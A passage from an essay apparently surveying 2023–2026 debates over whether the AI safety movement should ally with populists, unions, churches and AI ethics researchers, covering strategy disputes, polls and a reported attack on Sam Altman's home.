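People in the AI safety camp disagree about whether they should want such allies. For years they mostly worked through experts and officials. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this "inside game" with parts of Biden's executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and some of the EU's AI Act. Neither the order nor the act has survived intact. Experts who had persuaded one government had little voter support when the next one changed policy.

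Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, goes further, arguing that fears about jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks could get extinction on to the political agenda if the safety camp gave up some control over the message. Alex McCoy of Humans First, which also organised the MAGA supporters' letter to Trump, says that people with such fears may also believe in "Skynet", the murderous AI of the Terminator films. The essay describes a protest march in San Francisco in March 2026, where between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, carried signs that few passers-by would have understood. Meanwhile, an NBC News poll found voters more negative about AI than about ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

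The message tests described earlier support the essay's point about jobs and children. They don't show that someone who joins a campaign to protect jobs will later campaign against superintelligence. The essay also has an indirect connection to the strategy it recommends, since the Future of Life Institute donates to Transformer's publisher.

Gideon Futerman made a more theoretical case for an alliance in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. Safety and ethics researchers argue about whether language models are close to superintelligence or are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them. Futerman thinks the answer hardly matters politically. He argues that if the models are parrots, companies are using dreams of AGI to excuse the harm they do now, and if superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases a few firms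 make decisions for the rest of humanity and answer to nobody, so he thinks both camps should want to slow these firms down, reduce the hype and bring them under public control.

Futerman cites solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as a precedent. Futerman says much smaller coalitions have held it back for at least a decade. But unlike AI, geoengineering didn't have hundreds of millions of customers or investors expecting to get rich.

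The bigger difficulty is that people who agree about who is to blame can still want opposite remedies. They disagree, for example, about whether companies should release their models freely. Stopping the leading laboratories would also leave today's biased software in use. Futerman doesn't claim that the camps agree on such details, and would reply that stricter control of research would at least stop new harms at their source.

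### Arguments for caution

Some people worry that a broad movement will lose sight of its aim. In 2024, Yudkowsky complained about the use of "AI safety" for everything from extinction to fair lending, because these are "different risks" that need different thinking. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) also quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wanted people to name the particular problem they meant. Two years later, the institute published 33 principles on issues ranging from self-replicating AI to compulsive chatbot use.

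That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the declaration lists each problem separately. The danger is that a legislator may be able to act on only a few of them. A government that wanted to look responsive would probably require labels for AI-generated content rather than ban superintelligence, because labels would only annoy some companies, while a ban would stop them from developing it.

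Others fear that the cause will come to belong to one party. In 2024 some in the industry already worried that conservatives would dismiss AI safety as "woke AI" if it included bias and diversity. The 2026 elections make this more likely for a different reason, because Democrats won by attacking technology billionaires and Casar has promised to keep doing so. Trump can still veto their bills. In *The Flood*, written in July 2026, Leicht warned that AI employees newly rich from share sales could make the problem worse by giving all their money to a handful of similar organisations. He reports that conspicuous industry spending had already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI.

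Supporters of a broad movement answer that their list of allies is the best protection against this. An issue is harder to call left-wing when Blackburn, Roy and an archbishop support it. In a poll by the institute in May 2026, 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. The institute has an interest in that result, but the figure would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

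Leicht's more basic objection is that populists make unreliable allies. In an essay written before the 2026 campaign, he argued that they understand the technology poorly and hold their present views on safety more or less by accident. Politicians out of power can propose dramatic bills, but might act quite differently if they had to govern. He preferred a bargain with the "tech right", Trump's allies in Silicon Valley, who would get a single national law in exchange for rules on the most advanced AI. He thought the tech right at least understood what they were regulating.

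Events since then have weakened both halves of this argument. Bannon's plan to expel Chinese researchers would do little for safety and would make a treaty less likely, which is the sort of thing Leicht feared. But the technology industry's friends persuaded Trump to back away from his executive order in May, so they haven't been dependable partners either. Populists were useful in July 2025, when they only had to call their senators.

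### After the attack on Altman's home

A mass movement also has less control over its members. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the addresses of other AI executives. He had written about extinction online and posted 34 messages in a public chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

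Opponents can now associate anyone who warns of extinction with a man accused of trying to burn down a house. Small, cautious organisations can at least choose their members, but anyone can join a chat group. Many of the people on Instagram and Reddit who cheered the attack weren't part of the safety camp, and they are roughly the people a broader movement would hope to recruit.

*The AI safety movement needs normies* draws the opposite lesson. It suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of telling people they are about to die before giving them anything useful to do about it. A large, peaceful campaign could offer frightened people a petition, a union or a candidate to support. This is plausible, but one attack can't settle it, and the suspect had already found a peaceful organisation with plenty for volunteers to do.

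### A safety movement without extinction

In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a different basis for agreement. They think most people who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong, and are making AI less safe. But they credit the safety camp with noticing that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and say the case for spending more doesn't depend on superintelligence.

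AI makes some existing problems worse, and a movement could demand better defences against them whatever its members believe about rogue AI. Cyberattacks are one example. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has warned that losses from a major attack could be more than insurers can absorb, and in 2022 it ruled out cover for severe state-backed attacks. Narayanan was teaching students about failures that could take down most of the internet before AI agents were a concern. Slower damage would count too, such as the decline of journalism, which chatbots speed up by sending far fewer readers to news sites than search engines do.

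Research may already be closer to this position than public debate is. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár reviewed 383 papers on AI safety published up to November 2023 and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh argues that a broader agenda makes coalitions easier because specialists in security, ethics and engineering can see that their expertise is relevant. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reaches a similar conclusion from outside the field. Its writers, who have spent their careers disputing apocalyptic claims about the environment, say that software doesn't have to be conscious or independent to do terrible damage.

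People who fear extinction have a strong reply, which is that a movement that gave up its most striking claim might have better arguments but lose its audience. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that sober warnings about pandemics achieved little, and that the hacks of summer 2026 got far less attention than Coxon's talk of everyone dying.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that louder warnings lead to better policy. The warnings since September have so far produced more bills than laws, which gives them some support. But anyone who agrees with Hubinger about the odds of extinction can't treat it as a matter of presentation. People who share his view would welcome better insurance and stronger power grids, but they think humanity could still lose control of AI.

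### Refusing to join

Some AI ethics researchers don't want an alliance on any of these terms. Shazeda Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, wrote that the idea of safety behind that year's British summit left out people who had lost state benefits or been refused asylum because of a computer's mistake. While researching their later paper on the safety community's culture, she and her colleagues found that newcomers with no ties to effective altruism still had to pass through institutions shaped by that culture. Joining forces could mean that the smaller, poorer field adopts the larger one's priorities.

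The declaration partly answers this objection. Its organisers brought in unions and churches without first asking them to become safety researchers, and kept companies out of the meeting. One of its principles forbids companies "undue influence" over the rules that govern them, which is close to Gebru's complaint about regulatory capture. However, the institute issued the invitations, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, has since signed.

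The text itself gives ethics researchers a better reason to hesitate. None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or racial bias, the subjects their field is best known for, which appear only in the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's separate statement. Someone who studies how AI systems treat immigrants may also be unwilling to share a platform with Bannon, who wants to remove researchers from American laboratories because of their nationality.

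Randi Weingarten, the head of the teachers' union, defends the declaration on practical grounds, despite its drawbacks. She sees it as a strategic alliance between opponents, and thinks lawmakers who could ignore her union alone will get nervous when churches and Republicans make the same demand. One of the organisers kept hearing a similar argument in New Orleans, that people "will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless AI goes right. Critics of the safety camp have heard this argument before and object to it as "deferred justice".

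Groups can refuse to join a coalition and still end up on the same side in a particular fight. In *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), the privacy group EPIC celebrated the same vote as the safety lobbyists and Bannon's listeners, and none of them had to endorse the others to oppose the moratorium. Staying out is a bigger disadvantage when the aim is a new law, because the people who write it decide whether it mentions discrimination.
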